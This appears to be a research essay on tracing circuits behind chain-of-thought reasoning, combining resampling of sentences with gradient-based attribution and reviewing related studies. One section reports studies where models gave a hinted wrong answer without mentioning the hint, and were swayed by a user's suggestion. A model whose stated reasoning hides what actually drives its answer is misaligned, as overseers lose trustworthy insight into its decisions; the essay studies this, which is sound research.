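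### Find the sentence, then trace the circuit

A researcher could first resample the text to find a decisive point, which doesn't require gradients. They could then use gradients to find components at that point, since those gradients don't have to pass through a sampled token, and check the result.

The first stage scores every sentence by resampling. When the model succeeds half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 144 sentences, the largest difference by chance alone would be nearly 20 points, so the top-scoring sentence needs a second test on fresh rollouts.

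The researcher then has to find the token at which good and bad continuations separate. At sentence 13 of the binary problem, one replacement began "Let me try converting the number to decimal" and led to the right answer. Another began "Let me try converting the first few digits" and led to a wrong one. The two sentences match until one continues with "number" and the other with "first". Two rollouts are weak evidence, but the researcher can sample more after each of these words to test whether the choice of word affects the answer.

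In the second stage, the researcher keeps the text up to "converting the" fixed and uses the logit of "number" minus the logit of "first" as the output measure. This is an ordinary circuit discovery problem that attribution patching or an attribution graph can handle. Finally, the researcher ablates the highest-scoring components, lets the model continue and checks whether its success rate changes.

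Testing 20 components with 400 rollouts each takes about 34 million tokens. Adding the 30 million from the first stage brings the total to 64 million, or 1.5% of the tokens needed to ablate all 10,000 components.

In the A/B example, resampling supplies the 0.7 and the gradient supplies the 0.25. If *V*(*v*) is the chance of success after token *v*, a component's text-mediated effect through that position is

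Σ *V*(*v*) · ∂*p*(*v*)/∂*z*

summed over all the tokens that could come next. The full text-mediated effect adds up such terms for every position, averaged over traces. A policy gradient estimates the whole sum, but noisily. The two-stage procedure keeps only one term and spends its rollouts on measuring that term well.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) come close to this procedure in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, where they look for important tokens and then for the attention heads responsible for them. Their models solve logic puzzles by writing steps in a strict symbolic format. Most tokens with a probability below 0.8 involved one of three choices: which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

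For each kind of choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ only in what determines that choice. For example, they changed a fact in the puzzle and the matching entry in the working, so that a different premise became the right one. They patched each head's activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, then measured which heads pass information to which others. About 3% of heads specialized in retrieving facts and rules. Removing the heads they found greatly reduced performance on two logic benchmarks but only slightly on a test of general knowledge.

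The strict format makes the prompts line up, whereas ordinary traces don't. It also makes low probability a reasonable sign of an important choice, because the format leaves little freedom in wording. In ordinary prose, a word can also have low probability because the model splits its probability between "so" and "therefore". Even in the puzzles, two premises might lead to the same conclusion in either order. Resampling would separate the choices that change the answer from those that don't.

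*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find important positions and then patches them. The models received descriptions of moral conflicts, with or without a user's suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, although a search found mentions of it in only 113 of 500 responses.

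To see where the suggestion acts, Im and colleagues hold a response fixed and run the model on it with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They train a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the predictions from one prompt match those from the other. They then use integrated gradients to score the edit at each token. The results of zeroing individual edits correlated with these scores, with a median correlation of 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in the DeepSeek model.

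High scores were common on the words of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation. When the researchers patched the original model's activations at such positions, they recovered part of the suggestion's influence. A sentence-level analysis could easily overlook a line break. But because the response is fixed, the training objective gives the same weight to a change in wording as to an equally large change in a choice that decides the answer.

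Neither study uses resampling to choose where to look. Zhao and colleagues did something similar to the final check when they corrected a multiplication error by changing a feature and letting the model continue, but they already knew which step was wrong.

### What the two stages would miss

Some influences on a chain of thought build up over many sentences, with no single decisive one. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model progressively longer openings of each trace, and sampled 100 rollouts from each opening. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the openings got longer. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often,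 so part of its effect was to reduce backtracking.

Suppose 50 sentences each raise the chance of the hinted answer by 1 percentage point. Together they add 50 points, but testing each sentence with a standard error of 7 points would probably detect none of these effects. A component that carries the hint could act at all 50 sentences without appearing in a circuit for one decisive token. Im and colleagues' approach suits this case better because it covers the whole response.

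Redundancy causes a similar failure. If either of two sentences is enough to lead the model to the right method, removing one changes little, and both get low scores. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully address this. Repeated resampling helps when the second sentence repeats the first, but not when the second sentence reaches the same result by different reasoning.

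The circuit also explains only the choice at one token, given the text before it. It leaves out the components that led to that choice by shaping the earlier text. It can also miss a component whose activations at that point affect later reasoning through attention without changing the token. A researcher could find this effect by ablating the component and sampling new rollouts, but would first need a reason to test that component.

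Finally, a decisive sentence in one trace may not occur in another. However, Scalena and colleagues found that separate traces for the same maths problem tend to pass through the same confident but temporary answers. Two traces from gpt-oss-20b typically shared 71% of the distinct temporary answers that appeared in either.

Macar and colleagues used another kind of regularity in a study of how Qwen3-8B judges job applications. They sampled 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the effects within each group. For example, sentences that called a candidate's earlier job more senior made an interview less likely. A researcher could trace a circuit at every sentence in a group and average the scores. But similar sentences may come from different mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues' mixture of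 addition and box questions shows that averaging can merge two circuits into one.
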